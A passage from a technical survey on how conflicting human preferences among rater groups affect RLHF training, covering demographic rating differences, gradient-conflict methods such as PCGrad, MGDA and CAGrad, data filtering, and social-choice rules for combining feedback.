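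Two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of its participants back to test personalisation by talking to four models without knowing which was which. A pooled model had been trained with DPO on everyone's choices, and an individually tuned model had also learned a short code for each participant. Participants picked the individually tuned model's opening response 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5% of the time, but the difference was just short of significant after correction for multiple tests. After full conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, which was significant.

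PRISM probably contains some information about individuals, but not much compared with what people have in common. Both models beat the original by more than they differed from each other. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gap between them, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

### Differences between demographic groups

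*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* reports that ratings differed between demographic groups among 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts related to gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

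The study then trained seven language models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's. The text was more emotionally aware when the ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives, and when they came from White rather than Black participants. The differences were all between three and five percentage points.

These results show that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, but not that the groups want opposite things. If a group already finds most responses emotionally aware, its ratings push the model to change less. The groups could therefore agree on which responses are better and differ only in how generously they rate them. Their gradients might then differ in length but still point in similar directions.

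It is also unclear whether other raters from the same groups would produce the same differences. All seven models learned from the same people, so agreement among the models doesn't show that the differences would recur with other raters. The qualities tested were also chosen because the groups' ratings had already differed on them. Models trained on random groups of raters would provide a better baseline. Raters also disagreed substantially within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

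Prabhakaran and colleagues took this kind of internal disagreement into account. Their group association index divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}.$$

An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. On DICES-350, the index was 1.26 for White men and 1.14 for Latine raters, but 0.75 for White women and 0.54 for Asian women. The average gradient of a group with such a low index would represent its members poorly.

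After correction for multiple tests, only the index for White men remained significant, and that group had just nine raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's cohesion to its tendency to mark conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. These men may have the same idea of harm as other raters but need more of it before they call a conversation unsafe.

In a larger dataset, D3, about 4,300 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were. More groups remained significant after correction in this dataset, including raters from sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22). The highest index, 2.23, belonged to people over 50 in the region that includes China. Their agreement with one another was only 0.14, but the index was high because their agreement with outsiders was even lower, at 0.06.

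Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for polarisation, which occurs when an item's ratings cluster at two separate points on the scale. They compared the polarisation of each group's ratings with that of random groups of the same size. They applied this test to both DICES datasets and two others on toxicity and hate speech, and concluded that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarisation.

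The evidence on African American raters is fairly weak, because their score changes sign between datasets: −0.04 on DICES-350, 0.09 on DICES-990 and 0.21 on one of the other datasets. It is also unclear what the sign means. By the paper's formula, a positive score means that a group is more divided internally than a random group, but the text describes it as disagreement with other groups.

The significance test is also flawed. It compares the observed score with the average score of the random groups, so drawing more random groups makes almost any difference significant. Even a score of −0.0017 counted as significant. A permutation test would avoid this.

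In the paper, estimates of polarisation became steadier as the number of raters per item grew, but improved little beyond about 20. Many datasets have only three to five raters per item. With so few, some items looked polarised in every possible group of three or more raters, so no way of dividing the raters could have explained their disagreement.

### Datasets that contradict each other

Movva and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement between datasets. In LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes did well on Reddit and LMArena but badly in Anthropic's data, PRISM and Community Alignment.

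These conflicts affect training. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 LMArena votes that most strongly reflected the dislike of refusals, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would score 25%). But differences between LMArena's users and Anthropic's annotators may not be why the datasets conflict, because the prompts and responses differ too. The same person might well vote for a joke on Reddit and choose the serious answer in a paid study.

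One apparent value conflict in Community Alignment comes from annotators rejecting irrelevant answers. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. A gradient computed from these choices would still push a reward model against sustainability, and a group that had seen more of these examples would appear more opposed to it.

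### Grouping by values or past choices

Demographic groups are easy to form, but they often say little about how a person will judge. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared them with two alternatives. One was to give a language model some of a person's past ratings directly. The other was a value profile, a short description of the person's apparent values that a language model writes after reading those ratings. They measured the information in each as the amount by which it lowered the loss on the person's other ratings:

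$$\text{information} = \text{loss without it} - \text{loss with it}.$$

Past ratings were the most informative, and the best value profiles kept more than 70% of that information. Demographics added little except on OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. In one of the four large datasets behind these conclusions, each "rater" is a value or duty, so only three contain evidence about people. The results for PRISM were too noisy to settle the question for preference data.

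Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to group raters, which works even when raters haven't rated the same items. Their algorithm chose a few profiles from 100 candidates and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted the rater's past ratings. On DICES-990, two groups kept 60% of the information in individual ratings and predicted ratings better than grouping by country did. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other a strong reaction to overt negativity. With four groups, the groups didn't match demographic categories. On OpinionQA, by contrast, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the algorithm wasn't given the raters' politics.

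Grouping annotators by demographics may often average out the differences that a gradient comparison is meant to find. Clusters based on past choices should give a stronger contrast, but they may not differ in values. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values could explain the same ratings, so the value the language model infers is a guess. In Community Alignment, clusters based on past choices might simply separate people who like lists from people who like paragraphs.

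Grouping people by the values they state avoids this guesswork. PRISM's participants described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave, and an analyst could group them by these descriptions without looking at their choices. There is little evidence on how well this would work. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, models that received only a participant's demographics averaged a rating of 52 out of 100, while models that also received a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past conversations averaged 59. But the summary combined stated preferences with past choices, and response length had a large effect on the ratings.

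Groups formed from choices also need testing on separate comparisons, because the original ones can make chance differences look like disagreement. Suppose many raters each toss a coin to choose between a direct and a cautious answer in ten comparisons. An analyst groups those who picked the direct answer at least six times, and separately those who picked it at most four times. On average, the first group will have picked it 66% of the time and the second 34%. If the model predicts 50%, the two groups' gradients on these choices will have a cosine of −1. On the next ten comparisons, both groups will pick the direct answer half the time.

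Shuffling raters afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the shuffled groups weren't selected for being different. Sorensen and colleagues tested their clusters on separate ratings and on people whose ratings weren't used to choose the profiles.

In one of its methods, *Labels have Human Values* forms groups by clustering the written reasons for each judgment. To predict a new judgment, the system chooses a group based on the reason given for that same judgment. A reason such as "this would put people in danger" reveals much of the answer, so good predictions don't show that the groups have stable values. Choosing the group based on the reasons for a person's earlier judgments would be a fairer test.

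Even with separate data, a cluster may reflect a stable habit, such as always picking the longer response or the one on the left. An analyst should therefore check whether length, layout or position predicts the cluster's choices equally well.

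## Can a training step satisfy groups whose gradients conflict?

One training step can lower two groups' losses at once unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Such a step exists even when the cosine between the gradients is strongly negative, and several optimisation methods are designed to find one. When the gradients are exactly opposed, every step that helps one group hurts the other, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each group. Published tests of these methods on language models involve conflicts between objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not between groups of human raters.

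### Combining two conflicting gradients

Suppose group A's gradient is $g_A = (3, 0)$ and group B's is $g_B = (-1, 1)$, so the cosine between them is −0.71. Ordinary training takes a step against their sum, $(2, 1)$. A small step against a direction $d$ lowers each group's loss in proportion to the dot product of $d$ and that group's gradient. The dot product is 6 for A but −2 + 1 = −1 for B, so B's loss rises.

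Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If the product of two gradients is negative, PCGrad projects each one onto the plane perpendicular to the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B = (3,0) + 1.5\,(-1,1) = (1.5,\ 1.5),$$

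$$g_B' = g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A = (-1,1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(3,0) = (0,\ 1).$$

The sum is now $(1.5, 2.5)$. Its dot product with A's gradient is 4.5 and with B's is 1, so a small step against it lowers both losses. Each group's loss falls by about half as much as it would from a step against that group's own gradient at the same learning rate. In general the fraction is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two conflicting gradients, and it reaches zero only when they are exactly opposed. With three or more groups, the step isn't guaranteed to lower every loss, because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. PCGrad therefore goes through the other groups in random order.

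An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), dates from 2012, and *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to deep networks. MGDA takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{c_A,\, c_B \ge 0} \lVert c_A\, g_A + c_B\, g_B \rVert \qquad \text{with} \quad c_A + c_B = 1.$$

Here the weights are 5/17 for A and 12/17 for B, and the direction is about $(0.18, 0.71)$. Its dot products with the two gradients are equal, so both losses fall at the same rate.

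Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays close to the average gradient $g_0$. Within a limited distance of it, CAGrad picks the direction that does the most for whichever group gains least:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_{i}\ g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{with} \quad \lVert d - g_0 \rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert.$$

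With $c = 0$ this is ordinary training, and as $c$ grows large the direction approaches MGDA's. In the example, each step raises B's loss unless $c$ exceeds about 0.32, so a small $c$ can leave a group worse off.

| Method | Direction | Weight of $g_B$ relative to $g_A$ | Fall in A's loss per unit of distance | Fall in B's loss per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2, 1) | 1 | 2.68 | −0.45 |
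| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.88 | 1.54 | 0.34 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.60, 0.90) | 1.79 | 1.68 | 0.27 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 2.40 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

For two groups, all of these methods amount to reweighting the gradients at every step. In this example, giving B's gradient between 1.5 and 3 times the weight of A's would have lowered both losses, and the methods differ in which weight they use within that range.

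If two gradients have the same length, their plain sum never raises either loss, and PCGrad only makes the step longer. PCGrad changes the step's direction only when the lengths differ. This fits the account of Yu and colleagues, who say that conflicting gradients are not harmful by themselves. They hypothesise that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, because the gradients then overestimate the gain for one task and underestimate the harm to the other.

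Noise considerably weakens PCGrad's correction. Suppose the true cosine is −0.8 and A's gradient is twice as long as B's. Without noise, PCGrad would give B's gradient about 1.9 times the weight of A's. But noise can shrink the measured cosine to −0.04, as in the earlier example with 500 comparisons per group, and B's gradient would then get only 1.06 times the weight of A's. Training batches are usually smaller still, so PCGrad on real preference data may differ little from ordinary pooled training.

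### When the gradients are exactly opposed

If B's gradient is instead $(-1, 0)$, a step must reduce the first parameter to lower A's loss and increase it to lower B's, so no step can lower both. PCGrad's projections reduce both gradients to zero. MGDA gives B three times A's weight, and the weighted average is also zero. CAGrad still takes a step, using the average gradient $(1, 0)$ multiplied by $1 - c$. This lowers A's loss and raises B's, but more slowly than the plain average would.

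The model has then reached the Pareto set, the parameter settings at which no group's loss can fall without another's rising, although the gradients strictly show only that no small step helps every group. The pooled optimum, where the groups' weighted gradients cancel, is one such point, so a developer who has already trained to it can't help every group by combining the gradients differently.

Where training stops depends on the method. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses, PCGrad ends either at the optimum of the summed loss or at a point where the cosine between the two gradients is exactly −1. They argue that noise in small batches makes an exact −1 unlikely in practice, so training wouldn't get stuck there. MGDA can stop anywhere in the Pareto set. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad with $c$ below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss.

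In the medical example, the groups' gradients are exactly opposed whenever the model's prediction lies between their rates of 20% and 80%, so every prediction in that range is in the Pareto set. Under PCGrad or MGDA, a model that starts at 90% comes down to about 80% and stops, while one that starts at 10% rises to about 20% and stops, so the starting point determines which group's rate the model ends up near.

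DPO makes this worse because the model starts as a copy of its reference, so its predicted preference on every pair is exactly 50%. MGDA would therefore never move on this question, and the model would keep the reference model's behavior. CAGrad would reach the pooled rate from any starting point, which is 50% for groups of equal weight. If the average loss has only one minimum, as when only a reward model's final layer is trained, with a small penalty on the parameters, CAGrad produces the same model as ordinary training. In a deep network, the path can matter more because training can end at many different solutions.

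PCGrad's best published results come from settings where it is easier to satisfy several objectives at once. Yu and colleagues report an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning, but their models receive an identifier for each task and can behave differently on each. A pooled reward model receives no group identifier, so it can't score the same response differently for different rater groups.

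### Training on conflicting objectives

The versions for language models treat each objective as a separate task with its own preference labels. Objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness do compete. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that reward models trained on both frequently did worse than models trained on one. They also identified neurons that promote one behaviour and often suppress the other. But a single person can want both helpfulness and harmlessness and be glad of a compromise, while two groups with opposite values might both dislike one. Methods that work for competing objectives therefore may not work for conflicting groups.

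Some of the conflicts are also artificial, because they are built into the rewards. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the helpfulness reward rises with word count up to a cap, while another reward favours short answers.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to DPO in a method called RACO. The user gives each objective a weight, and the weighted sum of the gradients replaces the plain average. RACO then caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. If CAGrad's correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, RACO cuts the second correction weight from 0.7 to 0.2. It then rescales the correction to full length, so the cap has no effect when the whole correction comes from one objective.

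In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters had judged quality, and the shorter summary counted as the winner on conciseness. In 60% of pairs, the raters had preferred the longer summary, so the two objectives conflicted. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tracked how strongly they favoured each objective's winners on 2,000 held-out pairs. When the objectives had unequal weights, a plain weighted loss and a competing method called AMoPO generally improved the objective with more weight at the other's expense, while RACO improved both.

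All of the gain on both objectives must come from pairs on which the objectives already agreed. The measure converts the difference in log-probability between winner and loser into a number from 0 to 1. On a pair with opposite winners, the two objectives' numbers always add up to 1, so any gain in quality is an equal loss in conciseness. RACO may learn more from the pairs on which the objectives agree, which is useful, but it has no way to reconcile them when they conflict.

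In a second experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two other methods across four models and three weightings. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79% and were above 50% in 18 of the 24 comparisons. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. If so, a win rate must reach about 61% to be distinguishable from an even split. Nine of the 24 do, and none is low enough to show that RACO was worse.

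RACO's convergence theorem also limits what the method could do for a small group. Training converges toward a critical point of the user's weighted loss, so the weights still determine the outcome. If group A has a weight of 0.9 and group B has 0.1 in the worked example, following the weighted gradient raises B's loss by 2.5 per unit of step size. With $c = 0.4$, the value RACO used for most of its instruction-tuned models, the correction cuts this increase to about 1.0, so B's loss still rises at every such step.

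GAPO applies MGDA to reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that the objective with the smallest gradient has the most influence on plain MGDA, even though it often needs the least work. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length before computing the weights. With rater groups, the smaller group has the longer gradient near the pooled optimum, so plain MGDA would give most of the weight to the majority.

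The researchers trained Mistral-7B using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and computed gradients only for the last layer to save memory. They compared GAPO with plain MGDA and with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
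| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| Plain MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |

GAPO beat plain MGDA on both scores, but the scores came from the same two reward models used in training. The averages are less informative than the separate scores because the two scores have no common unit. GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF.

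A second version, P-GAPO, lets the user set the weights. It applies them to gradients of equal length and ignores the angle between them. It did better than a weighted sum of the two rewards in most cases with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which are closer to the situation of a minority group.

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) argue in *MGDA-Decoupled* that dividing each gradient by its length discards too much, since it treats a nearly solved objective like an unsolved one. Their method divides each gradient by its loss when computing the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. In a two-parameter test where both losses had the same optimum, it reached that optimum in 265 steps. Equal weights took 1,201 steps, and plain MGDA stalled. Such methods can help most in cases like this one, where gradients conflict during training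 even though the objectives are compatible.

The benefit on language models was small. The team trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the highest-rated responses in the dataset. The net win rate (wins minus losses) rose from its level before DPO by 2.3 points for a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 4.7 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compared with weighting the objectives equally, the gain on individual objectives was only 0.3 to 1.4 points, and the team didn't test whether that difference was significant.

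Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the objectives overlap too much for gradient geometry to matter much, and that DPO's pull towards the reference model makes the gradients more alike. They expect larger gains where objectives are more opposed. This is plausible for moderate conflicts, but the gain must disappear again as the cosine between the gradients approaches −1.

They also present MGDA as a protection for minorities. If four objectives have similar gradients and a fifth opposes them, following the average can make the fifth worse, while MGDA finds a direction that improves all five if one exists. MGDA ignores how many gradients point the same way, so four identical groups have no more influence than one. A group of five raters could therefore block a change that would benefit a group of five thousand. Because a small group's gradient is mostly noise, the five might even block a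 change they would have welcomed.

### Removing the comparisons that conflict

Developers can also leave the training step unchanged and remove the data that cause the conflict. *VC-Soup* (2026) selects data by how consistently the objectives' reward models favour the same response. It puts the reward models' scores on a common scale, takes the gap between the two responses under each objective, and computes a consistency score that is close to 1 when a comparison benefits every objective. The paper's reason for filtering is that inconsistent comparisons produce conflicting gradients. A strict version of this filter would discard 60% of RACO's summary pairs, and with them all the information in the data about how to trade quality against length.

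*CONGRAD*, by Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), a different team from GAPO's, uses gradients to filter preference pairs. The researchers trained models on ten languages, with 100 prompts in each. For every prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored them itself, and the best and worst became a preference pair. After each round of DPO, the researchers used PCGrad to combine the languages' average gradients into one consensus direction. In the next round, they kept the half of each language's pairs whose gradients had the highest cosine similarity to that direction.

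GPT-4o judged how often each trained model beat the original. Filtering began in the second round, and the table gives each method's best result from then on:

| Pairs kept | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| A random half | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Half with the largest gap in the model's own scores | 70.6% | 67.7% |
| Half least aligned with the consensus | 64.1% | 57.0% |
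| Half most aligned with the consensus (CONGRAD) | 72.6% | 68.6% |

CONGRAD came first with both models, and its advantage carried over to Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which were not in the training data. But the score-gap filter, which uses no gradients, was only one or two points behind. Li and colleagues take the improvement as evidence of interference between languages, but much of it could come from removing pairs that the model had scored badly. The two filters chose 214 of the same pairs, compared with the 197 expected by chance, and the researchers also read this as a sign that CONGRAD removes noise. The languages don't seem to have interfered with one another much overall, since training Gemma on all ten together gave 59.5%, while training it on one language at a time gave at most 49.1%.

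No human raters made choices in this experiment, so the filter had no minority's values to remove. With rater groups, it could do serious damage by removing them. Suppose the ten languages are replaced by ten groups of equal size, nine like group A and one like group B. Each group has judged 100 pairs. In 20 of them, one answer is garbled and everyone picks the other. The remaining 80 compare a direct medical answer with a cautious one, and the groups like A split 80 to 20 while the group like B splits 20 to 80, as before. The example assumes that the model starts at 50% on every pair and that the two kinds of pair involve perpendicular directions of equal length.

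The gradients of the A-like groups and of B then have a cosine of −0.70. PCGrad reduces the majority's pull on the medical question but doesn't remove it, because nine groups lean one way and one the other. The consensus direction has a cosine of 0.95 with choices against garbled answers, 0.32 with choices of the direct answer and −0.32 with choices of the cautious one. Keeping the best-aligned half of each group's pairs changes the data as follows:

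| Share of medical choices that favour the direct answer | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine groups like A | 80% | 100% |
| Group B | 20% | 53% |
| All groups together | 74% | 95% |

Group B still supplies a tenth of the data, so counting comparisons per group would not reveal a problem. But B now appears to lean slightly towards the direct answer, because the filter kept all 16 of its direct choices and only 14 of its 64 cautious ones. No cautious members of the majority remain. A model trained on the filtered data would look more accurate on filtered test data, because the people it fails are missing there too.

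Influence-based pruning carries a similar risk when the validation data mostly reflect the majority, but CONGRAD more directly removes comparisons because they disagree with the consensus. Rating mistakes and dissent are both concentrated at the bottom of CONGRAD's ranking, so a developer could instead send those comparisons back to the same raters, and to others in their group, before deciding whether to delete them.

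## How should the feedback be combined once a conflict is confirmed?

How to combine raters' conflicting choices depends on why the developer collected them. A split between two groups can call for retraining the raters if they are standing in for the developer, giving more weight to the reliable ones if they are reporting on a fact, or holding a fair vote if they are deciding how a model should behave. A vote also needs a counting rule, and common rules can pick different winners from the same choices.

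### What are the raters for?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's own standards to cases that the developer has no time to judge. Under "evidence", they supply information, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", they have some right to settle the question because they represent the wider population. Each role implies different raters and a different response to a conflict:

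| Role | Suitable raters | What a conflict means | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | At least one group is misapplying the developer's standard | Clarify the standard and retrain the raters |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | At least one group is wrong | Weight raters by reliability, or ask experts |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Record the share on each side |
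| Authority | A random, representative sample | The voters disagree | Choose a fair rule for counting votes |

The medical example can fall under any of these roles. Whether a dose is correct is a question of fact. Coyne leaves tone mostly to developers, because they have a stake in how their products talk to people. Whether a chatbot should advise people about scans at all is closer to the politically contested questions for which Coyne recommends authority. One comparison can mix all three, so Coyne advises developers to collect separate judgments on each.

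Developers can rarely treat existing preference data as a vote. Coyne argues that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to respect their decisions. Ouyang and colleagues intended to meet neither condition for InstructGPT. They described their work as "aligning to our preferences" and screened candidates for the labeling job partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' judgments, with a soft cutoff of 75%. A developer can use a conflict within such a pool to identify a question that divides people, but counting the pool's choices would not make the outcome legitimate.

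Groups can also appear to have conflicting values because the instructions don't say what role annotators should take. One group might judge by what company policy requires, and another by what its community would want.

### Weighting raters by reliability

When raters judge a question of fact, it makes sense to trust some of them more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) estimates each rater's reliability and each comparison's true label together. The method starts with provisional labels, measures how often each rater agrees with them, recomputes the labels with more weight on the raters who agree more often, and repeats. It then drops ties and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree.

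This raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama-3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref from 35.6% to 38.3% on a standard benchmark. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. But HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated ratings in the same list position as if they came from the same person. Part of the gain probably comes from discarding unclear comparisons, because the share classed as ties rose from 12% to 32%. Even on MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had rated very few comparisons.

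The method assumes that every comparison has one true preference, so it handles value conflicts badly. Like the method of Hosseini and colleagues, it follows a consistent majority's preference and can count a minority's choice of the cautious answer as evidence for the direct one.

### One set of choices, several winners

Suppose group A makes up 70% of raters and group B 30%, and raters always pick the answer they value more. They compare a direct answer, a cautious one, and a mixed one that gives a tentative answer and suggests seeing a doctor if symptoms persist. A values these at 1, 0 and 0.3, and B values them at 0, 4 and 1. A group's regret is the value it places on its favourite answer minus the value it places on the answer it gets.

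| Answer | Value to A | Value to B | Average share of comparisons won | Average value per person | Value to the worse-off group | Larger of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0 | 4 | 30% | 1.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.3 | 3 |

Pooling the comparisons selects the direct answer, which A's majority prefers to both alternatives. Maximising average value selects the cautious answer because B cares so much about it. Maximin, which makes the worse-off group as well off as possible, selects the mixed answer. Min–max regret, which minimises the largest regret, selects the cautious answer.

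All of these rules except pooling assume that we can compare values between people, so that B's 4 is four times A's 1. We can't confirm this from the raters' choices. If we halve all of B's values, every rater still makes the same choices, but the direct answer now has the highest average, 0.7 to 0.6. If we instead rescale both groups' values to run from 0 to 1, the average favours the direct answer and min–max regret favours the mixed one. Maximin also depends on where each group's scale starts. Adding 2 to all of A's values leaves every choice the same but changes maximin's winner from mixed to cautious.

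### Why pooled training behaves like Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled reward training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that equals the average probability that a rater prefers a response to one of the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score.

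The reason is that the slope of the loss with respect to every score is zero at the pooled optimum. This requires each response's predicted average win rate to equal its actual one:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y').$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses, and comparing a response with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with the score $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. In the example, the scores are about 0.58 for direct, 0 for mixed and −0.58 for cautious.

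*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that Borda count favours answers with broad support over polarising ones, which a developer may well want. The survey also covers alternatives that use the same comparisons, but these don't necessarily help a minority. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which leads to Copeland's rule, where the response that wins the most pairwise votes ranks first. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. Both would choose the direct answer here.

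Borda count is vulnerable in practice because its ranking depends on which responses the developer includes in the comparisons and how often each one appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) estimated groups' values from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. Showing some options more often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136, even though nobody's opinions had changed.

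It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose B made up 40% of raters. If everyone chose honestly, the direct answer would win 60% of its comparisons and the mixed one 50%. If B's members pretended to prefer the mixed answer to the cautious one, the mixed answer would win 70% of its comparisons, and B would get its second choice instead of its last.

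### The case for average value

Shirali and colleagues argue that a model serving everyone should maximise average reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged. They therefore require a combination rule to give the same ranking whichever constants are added, and prove that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards does so. Maximin fails this test because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off. They favour weighting people equally, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged groups more weight.

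This argument is weaker if the developer has data beyond comparisons. Asking raters which answers are acceptable would give every group's scale a common reference point, and maximin would then be well defined. The proof also doesn't cover min–max regret, which uses the difference between an answer's score and that of each group's favourite, so adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't affect it.

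Averaging rewards across groups gives more weight to groups that choose more consistently, because the Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference. A group that picks its favourite 80% of the time gets a reward gap of 1.4, while one that does so 99% of the time gets 4.6. The second group would therefore count for over three times as much, even if it cared no more than the first and was only more careful.

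Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average at all, as the example with B's values halved illustrates. Shirali and colleagues describe what more information would allow. If the developer knows which pairs of choices came from the same person, it can estimate how much people's rewards vary and partly correct DPO. If every group judges every comparison, it can recover the average reward exactly from the cases where all groups agree:

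$$\frac{P(\text{all groups pick } y_1)}{P(\text{all groups pick } y_2)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \big[r_u(y_1) - r_u(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

The method discards every comparison on which the raters disagree, which can be most of the data. If one group picks the direct answer 80% of the time and another picks it 20% of the time, one rater from each would disagree on 68% of comparisons. With five groups of each kind and one rater per group, all ten raters would agree on about one in 4,800 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that recovers the average must discard every disagreement.

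In a test with three simulated groups, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each comparison until all three groups agreed, so the test didn't measure the harm from discarding data. For practical use, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the dataset for DPO.

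### Protecting the worst-off group

There are two quite different ways to train for the worst-off group. One is to raise the lowest reward that any group receives. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) does this using several reward models. The other, group-robust training, gives more weight to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. Coyne cites a 2024 version by Ramesh et al.

Predicting every group's preferences well doesn't guarantee that each group gets good answers. Suppose 90% of raters pick the direct answer four times in five and the rest pick it one time in five. A pooled model predicts that the direct answer is picked 74% of the time, with a loss of 0.51 for the majority and 1.14 for the minority. Minimising the larger loss gives a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69 for both groups. The reward gap between the two answers is then zero, so training doesn't push the language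 model toward either one, and everyone gets whichever answer the model favoured before training.

Label noise makes this worse. If one group guesses, its loss cannot fall below 0.69, so minimising the largest loss again leads to a prediction of 50%, even if the other group is 90% sure. A developer should rule out guessing before using group-robust training.

Maximin rewards avoid this problem, but they don't account for how large each group is or how much the others lose. They can also produce a bland answer that neither group likes much. Letting the model vary its answers improves the expected result. In the three-answer example, giving the direct answer 80% of the time and the cautious one 20% is worth an average of 0.8 to each group, while the mixed answer is worth 0.3 to one group and 1 to the other. But someone in B who asks only once would probably get the direct answer, which is worth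 nothing to them.

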